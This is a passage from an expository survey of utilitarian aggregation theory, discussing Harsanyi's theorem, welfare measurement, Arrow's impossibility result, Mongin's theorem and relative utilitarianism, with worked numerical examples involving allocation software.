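The objection assumes that there is a fact about how much better one outcome is for a person than another, apart from how she ranks gambles. Greaves doubts that there is a single such fact. She compares the case to moving cubic packages of different sizes. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but the question of whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide has no answer until someone specifies what "twice as big" means. The answer is yes if it means twice the side length, and no if it means twice the face area or volume.

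Greaves tentatively concludes that before decision theory developed in the 1940s, people could say which lives were better, but their use of "well-being" had not settled how to measure the differences between them. If so, Harsanyi was free to stipulate that the vNM scale measures well-being. A physicist may similarly stipulate that "mass" means rest mass, although Newton's followers had no reason to distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. With well-being measured on the vNM scale, Harsanyi's theorem supports a form of utilitarianism. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that it supports only weighted utilitarianism, which allows one person's welfare to count for more than another's.

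Greaves uses this account to explain why Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other. Harsanyi thought that anyone who followed his formula but refused to call vNM utility welfare was engaged in a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined someone who, when asked what the welfare numbers stand for if not vNM utility, answers that they reflect his own introspection. Greaves finds both attitudes inadequate. If every term needed its own measurement procedure, "force" and "mass" would be meaningless, since physicists cannot define either in isolation. But introspection cannot give a word a precise meaning if nothing else does.

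Much depends on whether another scale has a better claim to the word. Greaves considers three:

- If welfare is happiness, we could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states.
- On the same assumption, we could use whatever quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons.
- If the components of a good life, such as health and education, contribute to it independently, trade-offs between them would fix a scale.

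She doubts the independence that the third method needs. She sees no guarantee that either of the first two scales would track how much a change matters, whereas the vNM scale comes from judgements about which prospects are better. She concedes that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to a scale such as the count of happiness levels.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list further candidates. Health economists use time trade-offs, which give a health state the value 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in good health. This method assumes that welfare adds up over a life. In another method, people rank changes directly, for example by comparing exchanging x for y with exchanging z for w. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this method the most general because it puts no substantive constraints on welfare.

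The ranking of changes is the hardest of these for Greaves to dismiss. She treats it as a platitude that a hundred dollars does more for someone who can barely afford food than for someone comfortably off. Ordinary judgements therefore rule out some scales, and her defence requires them to be too vague to rule out vNM utility. That seems plausible for small differences in spacing, but less so for someone who firmly judges two improvements to be equally large and yet refuses an even gamble between them.

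If Greaves is right about the vagueness, a prioritarian may also choose a scale that respects the settled uses of the word. The planner's ranking would be the same, but it might not be utilitarian on that scale. Harsanyi's premises would still constrain what the planner does, but whether her ranking counted as utilitarian would depend on the choice of scale.

### Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem

Sen had complained that Harsanyi never defined welfare independently and then showed that the planner adds it up. Fleurbaey and Mongin take this as a suggestion. They introduce a classical utilitarian who can already measure each stakeholder's welfare wᵢ on a common scale and who ranks outcomes without risk by w₁ + … + wₙ. They then assume the following:

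1. Each stakeholder's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, with a continuous utility function uᵢ.
2. Welfare and utility rank sure outcomes in the same order. The spacing may differ, so uᵢ = fᵢ(wᵢ), where fᵢ is some increasing function.
3. Outcomes are allocations of goods with no gaps between them, welfare varies continuously across them, and one person's welfare can change without anyone else's changing.
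4. The utilitarian's ranking of sure outcomes can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin call this Assumption H.

Since the extended ranking meets Harsanyi's conditions, his theorem applies to it. With suitable zeros, the utilitarian's own vNM utility is b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ for some weights b₁, …, bₙ. For sure outcomes it must also rise and fall with total welfare, so it equals f(w₁ + … + wₙ) for some increasing function f. Putting the two together gives

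f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = b₁f₁(w₁) + … + bₙfₙ(wₙ)

for every attainable combination of welfare levels.

This is a functional equation, meaning that its unknowns are functions, and few functions satisfy it. If t units of welfare move from one person to a second, the total stays the same, and so does the left-hand side. The fall in b₁f₁ must therefore equal the rise in b₂f₂. The fall can depend only on t and on where the first person started, and the rise only on t and on where the second person started. Because the two starting points can vary independently, both amounts must depend on t alone. A transfer of t units thus changes each person's utility by the same amount wherever that person started, and an increasing function with this property is a straight line. Fleurbaey and Mongin use a general result by Rado and Baker (1987) to cover any number of people and less regular sets of welfare levels.

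Each stakeholder's vNM utility is therefore a linear function of her welfare. Any other planner who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must rank options by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights can be unequal, because this planner, unlike the classical utilitarian, need not treat people equally. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that allowing unequal weights is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view, but they regard the measurement of welfare as the decisive stage.

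The argument depends mostly on Assumption H. In the example of Ann and Bob, each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. The outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) have the same total welfare, so the utilitarian must value them equally. The first two require b₁ = b₂. The third then requires √10 = 2√5, which is false, so no extension to lotteries can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions here. For example, if the utilitarian maximises expected total welfare, she prefers a coin toss that gives Ann and Bob 10 units each or nothing to a certain 2.5 units each, although both of them are indifferent.

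Given the other assumptions, H is true only if vNM utility already measures welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that no single assumption of theirs states this, and that Harsanyi could hardly exempt utilitarians from conditions he imposed on every rational planner. This is a good answer to someone who accepts those conditions for all planners and only doubts that they have anything to do with utilitarianism. But someone who thinks people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare can accept the first three assumptions and reject H. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that a critic can avoid their conclusion by rejecting the vNM or Pareto conditions for planners.

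Greaves argues that if "well-being" has no definite scale apart from gambles, then w₁, …, wₙ are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". A defender of Harsanyi can't rely on both replies, because Fleurbaey and Mongin start from the independent measure of welfare that Greaves rejects.

A second version of the theorem drops the requirement that outcomes have no gaps, so it can cover a finite menu. But it assumes that the utilitarian can already add up welfare for lotteries, which Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt classical utilitarians would have been comfortable with. It also requires the stakeholders' utility functions to be independent, so it does not cover the running example.

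### Utilities inferred from choices

Suppose a council uses software to allocate hours of home care, and the software learns people's utilities from their choices between gambles. Cara and Dev benefit equally from care. On a common scale, each has a welfare of 0 with no hours, 0.5 with two hours a week and 1 with four. Cara is cautious, and finds two hours for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of four hours and otherwise none. Dev is bold, and for him a 40% chance is enough. If the software sets no hours at 0 and four hours at 1 for both, it infers these utilities:

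| | No hours | Two hours | Four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Welfare of each | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If neither has any care and two hours become available, the software gives them to Cara, for a gain of 0.7 instead of 0.4. If both already have two hours and another two become available, it gives them to Dev, for a gain of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Each of these gains is 0.5 in welfare, so both decisions result entirely from how Cara and Dev feel about risk.

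More questions about gambles would only confirm the same numbers. Changing the weights does not help either. Multiplying Cara's utilities by 4/7 makes the first two hours worth 0.4 to both of them, but her gain from the next two falls to about 0.17, against Dev's 0.6. D'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* explains why no change of unit could remove the difference. Economists measure risk aversion by the curvature of a vNM utility function, and this measure stays the same whatever zero and unit we choose. It shows that Cara is more risk-averse than Dev, which is different from showing that she benefits more.

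On Greaves's account, the designer could reply that the first two hours do more for Cara's well-being, because the vNM scale defines the size of the benefit. But Greaves starts from a ranking of prospects by how good they are for the person, while the software has only a ranking based on the person's choices. She treats the two rankings as equivalent only if well-being consists in getting what one prefers. If Cara turned down the gamble because she misunderstood the probabilities, her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her.

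The designer could instead ask Cara and Dev to compare changes directly. If both judge the step from no hours to two to be as large as the step from two to four, the software could value two hours at 0.5 for both and maximise expected total welfare. But this correction can make the software override a unanimous preference. Suppose it must choose for two people, both as cautious as Cara, between two hours each for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of four hours each and a 40% chance of none. Both prefer the certain hours, which have a utility of 0.7 for each of them, compared with 0.6 for the gamble. The corrected software counts the certain hours as 1 in total and the gamble as 1.2, so it chooses the gamble.

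## From one profile to many

Sen's objection to Harsanyi went beyond his complaint about welfare. In a 1986 survey of social choice theory, he asked for a derivation of utilitarianism in which the weights are "determined independently of the utility functions to be aggregated", and preferably all equal to 1. Harsanyi's theorem does not provide one, because its weights can change with the profile. As d'Aspremont and Mongin point out, a formula whose weights depend on the utilities being added is not a utilitarian rule.

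### Why equal treatment needs a second profile

A planner who ranks lotteries by 3u₁ + u₂ can be described as giving stakeholder 1 more weight or as giving both stakeholders equal weight. This is because v₁ = 3u₁ represents the same preferences as u₁, and v₁ + u₂ gives the same ranking of lotteries. "Everyone has equal weight" therefore means nothing until someone fixes a common unit. Even then, equal weights in one profile could be a coincidence.

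Mongin rejects two shortcuts that writers on Harsanyi have used to get equal weights. The first, the rescaling just described, needs an axiom that lets us change one person's scale without changing the others', and nobody can state such an axiom for a single profile. The second directly requires the planner's function to be symmetric, so that W(u₁, u₂) = W(u₂, u₁). But the proof derives W for one particular pair of utility functions, so W could be symmetric only by luck. Equal treatment is a claim about what the planner would do if the two people swapped utilities, and the swap produces a second profile.

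Software that sets priorities among kidney patients has to handle a new profile with each new list of patients. Peitler and Schlag want a single rule for all settings because they think the principles for trading off people's well-being should be appealing in any application.

### Samuelson's case for a single profile

The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson took the opposite view. Their "social welfare function", which Bergson introduced in 1938 and Samuelson developed in 1947, ranks the ways to distribute goods among people with given preferences. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can have 13³ = 2,197 different profiles. Samuelson wrote in 1967 that Bergson needed "one and only one of the 2,197 possible patterns of individuals' orderings". Any of these patterns could be the one, but the ethical question arises only for the people who exist,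 with the preferences they have. If a hospital board has settled how to treat this month's patients, it is not obvious that it must also say how it would treat hypothetical patients.

Sen replied that if the profile can be any of the 2,197, Samuelson has in effect accepted a function defined on all of them but declined to link its values. Arrow made a similar reply in 1983. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, agree that the two camps disagreed about the linking conditions, not the number of profiles. A software designer who sides with Samuelson must still write code for every profile, but she doesn't require the verdict for one to depend on the verdicts for others. Her design therefore allows the weights to change between Monday and Tuesday.

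Samuelson's side did have a good reason to be wary of linking conditions, because the most famous of them leads to an impossibility.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow first presented his theorem in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). In its later, standard form, it concerns rules that take only orderings as input and that have at least three options to rank. It combines three conditions:

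1. For every profile of orderings, the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking.
2. If every stakeholder prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
3. The rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if two profiles agree on how each stakeholder ranks x against y, the rule ranks x against y the same way in both.

Only a dictatorship meets all three. Whenever one particular stakeholder prefers one option to another, the rule ranks the first higher, whatever anyone else wants.

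The Borda count violates IIA. In the running example it ranks A above B, by 4 points to 3. Suppose stakeholder 3, who ranks C first, B second and A last, moves C down to second place. She still prefers B to A, and the other two still prefer A to B. But B gains a point and ties with A, so the collective ranking of A and B has changed only because she changed her mind about C. Pairwise majority satisfies IIA because it compares only two options at a time, but it can produce a cycle, which violates the first condition.

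Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow's wording was slightly different. He required that the choice from a menu not depend on preferences about options outside it. He also assumed, without stating it as an axiom, that the same social ranking applies to every menu. Together these imply the condition on pairs, so a designer who wants to avoid the theorem's conclusion can question either one.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames IIA on the positivist philosophy of science that economists adopted in the mid-twentieth century, and calls its use in ethics an unfortunate idea. Peitler and Schlag retell his example of five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four children prefer x and one prefers y, and a rule that satisfies IIA can use only that information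 about their preferences. If the four instead gained a cure under x and the fifth lost one toy, the pattern of preferences would be the same, so the rule would have to give the same answer.

In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, tried to answer Samuelson's complaint by proving the impossibility for a single profile. IIA has no force when there is only one profile, so they replaced it with a form of neutrality, which says that if everyone ranks x against y as they rank z against w, the planner must also rank the two pairs alike. Suppose there are two stakeholders, and the planner sides with the first in one case where they disagree. By neutrality she must side with the first in every such case, however much the second stands to lose, so the first is a dictator. The proof needs a profile varied enough to contain every pattern of preferences over three options.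 Samuelson called the neutrality axiom "gratuitous", but he had praised IIA. Fleurbaey and Mongin find this close to inconsistent, because the standard proof of Arrow's theorem derives a form of neutrality from IIA and the Pareto principle.

Giving up IIA allows a fair rule based on rankings alone. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe one for sharing a stock of goods, close to a function that Samuelson sketched in 1977. For each person, the planner finds the fraction of the whole stock that this person considers as good as her own bundle. The planner then ranks allocations by the lowest of these fractions. If Ann's apples are as good to her as 40% of the stock, and Bob's loaves are as good to him as 55%, the allocation scores 40%. The planner needs to know only which bundles each person is indifferent between, not their utilities, and swapping people's names makes no difference. The rule violates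 IIA because the score depends on how Ann ranks a bundle that may not be in either of the allocations being compared.

### Preferences over gambles do not help by themselves

Harsanyi's stakeholders have vNM preferences over lotteries, but restricting people to such preferences is not enough to avoid the problem. Peitler and Schlag list five proofs of this, from Sen's in 1970 to Dhillon and Mertens's in 1997. The problem remains even though the restriction allows fewer profiles and preferences over gambles contain information about strength that a bare ranking lacks.

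In the running example, the equally weighted sum of the stakeholders' utility differences between A and B is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.2, so B wins. Multiplying stakeholder 1's utilities by 10 changes the sum to 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so A wins, even though stakeholder 1's preferences over gambles have not changed. The equally weighted sum therefore violates the requirement that the verdict depend only on people's preferences.

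Unequal weights also fail the requirement that rescaling one person's utilities leave the group ranking unchanged. If two stakeholders both have positive weight, we can find two options that they rank in opposite ways and reverse the group ranking by stretching one person's scale. A weighted sum meets the requirement only if a single weight is non-zero, which makes that stakeholder a dictator. The designer might keep the equal sum by fixing each person's scale, with her best option at 1 and her worst at 0. The ranking of two options then depends on which other options are available, so this rule violates IIA.

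Mongin proves the general result without assuming a sum in advance. Suppose the rule covers all vNM utility functions, satisfies IIA and strong Pareto, and gives the same ranking however we change each person's zero and unit. Then the rule must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities whenever their sums differ, and the stretching argument leaves only one non-zero weight. The rule can still consult a second stakeholder when the first is indifferent, which creates a hierarchy of dictators. If the planner must also satisfy continuity, even this hierarchy is impossible, because continuity and strong Pareto together give everyone a positive weight.

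### Mongin's theorem

Mongin's way out is to change what the rule takes as input. A social welfare functional, a device Sen introduced in 1970, assigns a ranking to each list of utility functions, U = (u₁, …, uₙ), instead of each list of orderings. Multiplying u₁ by 10 now produces a different input, and the rule is free to respond to it. Mongin's version has these conditions:

- The rule F covers every list of vNM utility functions on the set of options.
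- IIA holds for utilities: if U and U′ give each stakeholder the same utility for x, and the same utility for y, then F ranks x against y the same way in both.
- Pareto indifference holds in every profile.
- For every profile, the planner's ranking F(U) satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The options form a convex set with at least two dimensions. Lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle and qualify, but lotteries over two outcomes form only a line.

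This IIA is much weaker than Arrow's. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that Arrow's condition amounts to the utility version plus a ban on using anything in the utilities except each person's ordering. In the kindergarten, the utility version still excludes information about third options, but if the utilities are on a common scale, those for the two options being compared are enough to establish that the fifth child has far more at stake than the others.

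From these conditions Mongin derives weights a₁, …, aₙ such that, for every profile U, the planner ranks x at least as high as y exactly when

a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) ≥ a₁u₁(y) + … + aₙuₙ(y).

The weights are the same in every profile and, unlike Harsanyi's, are always unique up to a common positive factor. As before, strong Pareto makes them all positive.

Most of the proof goes into a lemma that the planner may consider only the utility numbers. If x and y have the same utilities in one profile as x′ and y′ have in another, she must rank x against y as she ranks x′ against y′. The planner who changes her weights overnight illustrates how the lemma works. On Monday, x has utility 1 for the first stakeholder and 0 for the second, and y has the reverse. She weighs the stakeholders equally, so she is indifferent. On Tuesday, the stakeholders have swapped utility functions, and she gives the second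 five times the weight of the first, so x scores 5 and y scores 1. A third option z and three imaginary profiles connect the two days. Each pair gives the utilities of stakeholders 1 and 2.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | any |
| Profile P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Profile Q | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Profile R | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | any |

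In P, x and y have the same utilities as on Monday, so by IIA the planner is still indifferent between them. Both stakeholders are indifferent between x and z in P, so by Pareto indifference she is too, and by transitivity she is indifferent between y and z. In Q, y and z keep their utilities, so by IIA she is still indifferent between them. Since x now has the same utilities as y, she is also indifferent between x and z. In R, x and z are unchanged and y has the same utilities as z, so she is indifferent between x and y. By IIA, she must then be indifferent between x and y on Tuesday too, but she ranks x well above y. Her change of weights has therefore violated IIA or Pareto indifference at some step.

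The condition on dimensions ensures that profiles like P, Q and R exist. A vNM utility function can't take arbitrary values on arbitrary lotteries. If z were a coin toss between x and y, its utility would have to lie halfway between theirs, and P would be impossible. With two dimensions there is always some option outside the line through x and y, and Mongin uses it in the argument.

Given the lemma, the same ranking of utility vectors applies to every profile. This ranking satisfies the vNM axioms because the planner's preferences do, so a function that preserves mixtures represents it. As in the single-profile proof, such a function is linear plus a constant.

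Anonymity then makes the weights equal. If a₁ were larger than a₂, the planner would prefer an option with utilities (1, 0) to one with (0, 1). If the stakeholders swapped utility functions, the two options would swap vectors and her preference would reverse, but anonymity requires it to stay the same. With equal weights the rule is the classical utilitarian sum, which meets Sen's demand about the weights. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had characterised the same rule in 1977, using an explicit axiom about comparisons between people where Mongin uses the vNM axioms for the planner.

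A follower of Samuelson might still object to imaginary preferences. D'Aspremont and Mongin therefore keep everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the utility functions that represent them, so the planner never has to say what she would do if people wanted something else. They derive one set of weights that applies to all representations, and the weights are equal once they add anonymity. To get this result, they replace Pareto indifference with a stronger condition, which requires from the start that options with the same utilities be treated alike across representations. Mongin had earlier judged domains of this kind less natural than the set of all profiles.

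### Where comparisons between people enter

The conclusion depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, although nothing in Mongin's list mentions such comparisons. They enter through the planner's independence axiom. Suppose she compares the utility vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). By independence, she must rank them the same way as their 50-50 mixtures with a third vector, say (0, 10), which are (1, 5) and (0, 5.5). Mixing halves every utility and then adds 5 to the second stakeholder's, without changing her ranking.

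In general, mixing multiplies everyone's utilities by a common factor and adds a separate constant for each person. A planner satisfies independence exactly when such changes don't affect her ranking of utility vectors. This is the standard way to formalize comparing units of utility between people without comparing levels. Mongin concludes that anyone who accepts the other axioms, and believes that the planner should respond to risk as von Neumann and Morgenstern prescribe, is committed to this kind of comparison and no other. Such a person can't switch to maximin for questions of income distribution, or declare that all comparisons are meaningless.

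Critics have called this circular, since the theorem seems to assume the comparisons it delivers. Broome answers that completeness already requires comparisons of some sort, because a planner who can rank any two options can rank a pair where one person gains and another loses. The theorem adds that the comparisons must be utilitarian. Mongin accepts the distinction but doubts that completeness is the only source of the comparisons, since transitivity and the decision to give the planner utility functions instead of preferences also matter. He sees no clear-cut way to tell where the assumption enters.

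*A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism* (Kaneko and Nzitat, 2007) addresses the same obscurity by splitting the aggregation into two steps. Each person first combines everyone's private preferences, as she imagines them, into her own ethical view, and an impartial observer then combines these views. In the first step, people compare utilities in their own minds, as they do in daily life, and the results may be arbitrary. The observer, however, needs a procedure that others could check. Software that decides for strangers needs one too, and people's everyday readiness to compare utilities is poor evidence that such a procedure exists.

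Mongin's theorem fixes the weights on whatever utility functions the rule receives, but it doesn't supply a common unit for them. Multiplying stakeholder 1's utilities by 10 still switches the choice from B to A, so the indeterminacy that Sen found in the weights is now in the choice of units.

Mongin himself claims only to have removed one major objection, and leaves these questions open:

- Why should the rule represent stakeholders by vNM utility functions at all? Weymark's square roots describe the same preferences. Mongin thinks a defender of expected utility can answer this, because the usual measure of risk aversion can be read directly from vNM functions, and Harsanyi wanted to connect attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. For the planner the question disappears, since the theorem concerns her ranking and never assigns her a utility function.
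- Do vNM utilities measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another? Mongin calls this perhaps the most vexing question. Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957 that it doesn't follow from the theory, and the experimental evidence Mongin cites is mostly unfavourable. He thinks only a normative claim could fill the gap.
- Should anyone accept the independence axiom? Since the economist Maurice Allais's work in 1953, critics have argued that a rational person may care about how widely the possible results of a gamble are spread.

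### When groups merge

All the profiles so far have had the same number of stakeholders, but a deployed system often serves groups that grow, shrink or combine. Suppose a council's software ranks projects separately for two districts, and in each district it gives double weight to whoever has been registered longest. Each district has two residents. The longest-registered resident gains 1 from a clinic rather than a library, and the other loses 1.9. The weighted total is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 in favour of the clinic, so the software ranks the clinic first in both districts. If the districts merge, only one person keeps the double weight. The total becomes 2 − 1.9 + 1 − 1.9 = −0.8, so the software now ranks the library first, even though it ranked the clinic first in each district separately.

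The extended Pareto principle, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1982, forbids this. If two groups with no members in common each rank x at least as high as y, the combined group must too, and it must rank x strictly higher if either group does. Applied to groups of one, it gives the ordinary strong Pareto principle. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, work out what the extended principle implies when every individual and every group has vNM preferences.

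Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi assume that everyone ranks two particular lotteries the same way. Setting the worse one at 0 and the better one at 1 puts each person's utility function on a definite scale. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to any merger of two groups, with each group treated as a stakeholder, so the combined group's utility function is a weighted average of the two groups' functions. The theorem alone would allow new weights for every merger, but they show that each person has one positive weight, which she keeps in every group she belongs to.

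With three stakeholders, we can see why by drawing their utility functions as the corners of a triangle. The function for stakeholders 1 and 2 together lies on the side between them, closer to whoever has more weight, and likewise for the other pairs. The function for all three must lie on the line from stakeholder 3's corner to the point for 1 and 2, and also on the two corresponding lines from the other corners. By Giovanni Ceva's theorem of 1678, these lines meet in a point only if the pairwise weights are consistent. For example, if stakeholder 2 counts twice as much as stakeholder 1, and stakeholder 3 counts three times as much as stakeholder 2, then stakeholder 3 must count six times as much as stakeholder 1.

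The argument fails if the triangle is flat. Suppose there are only three options. Everyone gives the first utility 1 and the second utility 0, while stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 give the third 0, ½ and 1. Suppose also that the third option has utility ¼ for the pair 1 and 2, ¾ for the pair 2 and 3, ⅜ for the pair 1 and 3, and 7⁄16 for all three together. Whenever two of these groups merge, the merged group's utility lies between theirs, so extended Pareto holds. But the figures for the pairs 1 and 2 and 2 and 3 imply that all three stakeholders have equal weight, while the figure for 1 and 3 gives stakeholder 1 five thirds of stakeholder 3's weight. The triangle can only avoid being flat if there are at least four options, so the theorem does not cover the running example.

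Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also let people's preferences vary, as long as everyone still ranks the two agreed lotteries the same way. With at least four people, each person's weight may then depend on who she is and on her own preferences, but not on anyone else's. If the rule is also anonymous and there are at least five people, her weight depends only on her preferences, so two people with the same preferences get equal weight. Mongin's IIA would not let a person's weight depend even on her own preferences. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's axioms do, and they don't limit how much more weight one set of preferences may receive than another. One option is to choose each person's weight so that the difference in weighted utility between her best and worst options is 1.

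## Relative utilitarianism

If we choose the weights so that everyone's best and worst options are exactly one unit apart, we get a rule called relative utilitarianism. It sets each stakeholder's worst option at 0 and her best at 1, and then ranks options by the sum. Starting from any vNM utility function uᵢ for stakeholder i, the rescaled function is

ūᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values of uᵢ. Someone who is indifferent between all the options gets 0 for each of them and has no effect on the ranking.

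The utilities in the running example already range from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism chooses B. Unlike the plain sum, it still chooses B if we multiply stakeholder 1's utilities by 10, because the rescaling turns 10, 9 and 0 back into 1, 0.9 and 0. The rule weights each uᵢ by 1/(maxᵢ − minᵢ), so it needs only the stakeholders' preferences over lotteries, and nobody has to judge beforehand how well off they are.

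The rescaled numbers are probabilities of getting one's best option rather than one's worst. When we add them up, a loss equivalent to a 10-percentage-point drop in one person's chance of her best option exactly cancels a 10-point gain for someone else.

This way of measuring strength of preference conflicts with IIA. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue that the conflict is unavoidable, because comparisons between people have empirical meaning only if they rest on what each person finds equally good. We can then tell that Ana prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x only by looking at how each compares x and y with other options.

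### What the axiomatisations add to Harsanyi

Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights, and several authors have looked for further axioms that leave only relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens show that a weakened version of Arrow's axioms is enough. Their main change is to IIA. They let the planner consider how strongly people hold their preferences, and require her to ignore only changes of mind about redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for every stakeholder. For example, a clinic site is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as a coin toss between two others. Dhillon and Mertens also need an intricate continuity axiom, because without it a person's weight could depend on how many others share her preferences.

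Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that starts from the planner's choices. Suppose everyone except Ana and Ben is indifferent between two lotteries. Moving from the first lottery to the second is worth 20 points of probability to Ana and costs Ben 10. If the planner is indifferent too, her choices reveal that she counts a point for Ben as much as two points for Ana. Börgers and Choo place three conditions on these exchange rates:

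- **Separability.** The rate between two people depends only on their own preferences. A planner may not give someone extra weight because her preferences are unusual, for example to protect a minority.
- **Invariance.** The rate stays the same when one person changes her mind only about a redundant option. This ends up ruling out a paternalist planner who gives less weight to people with "bad taste".
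- **Anonymity.** The rate does not depend on who holds which preferences.

Separability implies that each person's weight depends only on her own preferences. Invariance implies that this weight is constant. Suppose we change Ana's preferences by moving one option at a time between her best and her worst. Her weight doesn't depend on other people's preferences, so we can assume that everyone else is indifferent between these three options. The option that moves is then redundant, so by invariance her weight stays the same. Enough of these steps can turn any preferences into any others, so her weight is the same for all of them. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

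Börgers and Choo prove this only for at least three stakeholders and more than six times as many options as stakeholders, and they exclude profiles in which two people have identical preferences. They consider it reasonable to assume many options because there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens. They present the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and say that the axioms' normative plausibility is irrelevant to the paper, so a designer who wants a reason to adopt the rule must defend the axioms herself.

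Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* (2019), characterises a broader family of rules that return a set of winners instead of a ranking. His conditions allow groups to grow and merge. For instance, if two separate groups share some winners, the combined group must choose exactly those. His new condition concerns strength of preference. Suppose ten people prefer x to y only slightly, so that y is as good for them as a 90% chance of x and a 10% chance of a worse option z. An eleventh person has the same preferences with the options relabelled, so that she prefers y to x as strongly as each of the ten prefers x to z. The condition requires her preference to offset theirs exactly, so that x and y either both win or both lose.

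Relative utilitarianism belongs to this family, but so do rules with other scales. In one of Marchant's examples, the length of each person's scale is the number of distinct levels in her ranking, so someone who is indifferent between many options counts for less. Marchant chose his strength-of-preference condition because it refers only to observable preferences, and he does not claim that it is compelling or even appealing.

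### Equal weights from a single profile

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive equal weights from a single profile, which Mongin had thought impossible. They add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises. If two people disagree about a pair of lotteries, their preferences are equally strong, and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires the planner to be indifferent too. The strength of a preference is the difference in rescaled utility between the two lotteries.

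Suppose stakeholder 2 drops out of the running example. Stakeholder 1 prefers A to C with strength 1, and stakeholder 3 prefers C to A with strength 1. Impartiality therefore requires the planner to be indifferent between A and C. By Harsanyi's theorem, A scores w₁ and C scores w₃, so indifference makes the weights equal. The general proof applies the same argument to every pair of stakeholders. It requires preferences varied enough to make Harsanyi's weights unique. The preferences in the running example are not varied enough when all three stakeholders are present.

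Mongin argued that "equal weight" has no meaning until someone fixes a common unit. Karni and Weymark fix that unit in their definition of strength, so their result depends on accepting the definition. They ask why we should not use the square root of one person's rescaled utility and the cube of another's, since both would still run from 0 to 1. They answer that probabilities are a natural measure, that vNM utilities are easier to calculate with, and that two equally strong claims should remain equally strong when we mix the lotteries in the same proportions. They admit all three arguments are contentious.

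Two earlier versions also work with fixed preferences. According to Karni and Weymark, Edi Karni lets each person receive a separate lottery in *Impartiality: Definition and Representation* (1998). Karni assumes that people are equally well off if they have the same chance of getting their best outcome and otherwise get their worst. If the planner can give either of two people an equal gain on this scale, she must not care which of them gets it. This axiom compares people's levels of utility, whereas Karni and Weymark's compares their gains and losses. In *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000), Uzi Segal considers how to divide resources and varies the amounts available, so the planner has to be consistent across different sets of options.

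### Best and worst among which options?

A person's best and worst options depend on the list we consider. In the running example, suppose C becomes unavailable and we rescale everyone's utilities over A and B alone:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

A now wins by 2 to 1, although B won when C was available and nobody has changed her mind about A and B. If we keep the original scales, B still wins by 2.2 to 2.

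Peitler and Schlag trace this choice back to Arrow. They let the planner's ranking depend on the menu S as well as the profile, and show that no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

1. The ranking satisfies the vNM axioms.
2. It satisfies the strong Pareto principle.
3. It is anonymous.
4. It satisfies IIA, so preferences about options outside the menu make no difference.
5. It is menu-independent, so removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the others.

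In the running example, IIA means that when the menu contains just A and B, the planner knows only that two stakeholders prefer A and one prefers B. Menu independence then requires her to rank A and B the same way when C is added, so her ranking can't depend on whether stakeholders 1 and 2 find B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C.

Peitler and Schlag think that both IIA and menu independence exclude relevant information. They use Pearce's kindergarten example against IIA and an example from Sen (1993) against menu independence. In Sen's example, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two, because the second apple changes what it means to take one.

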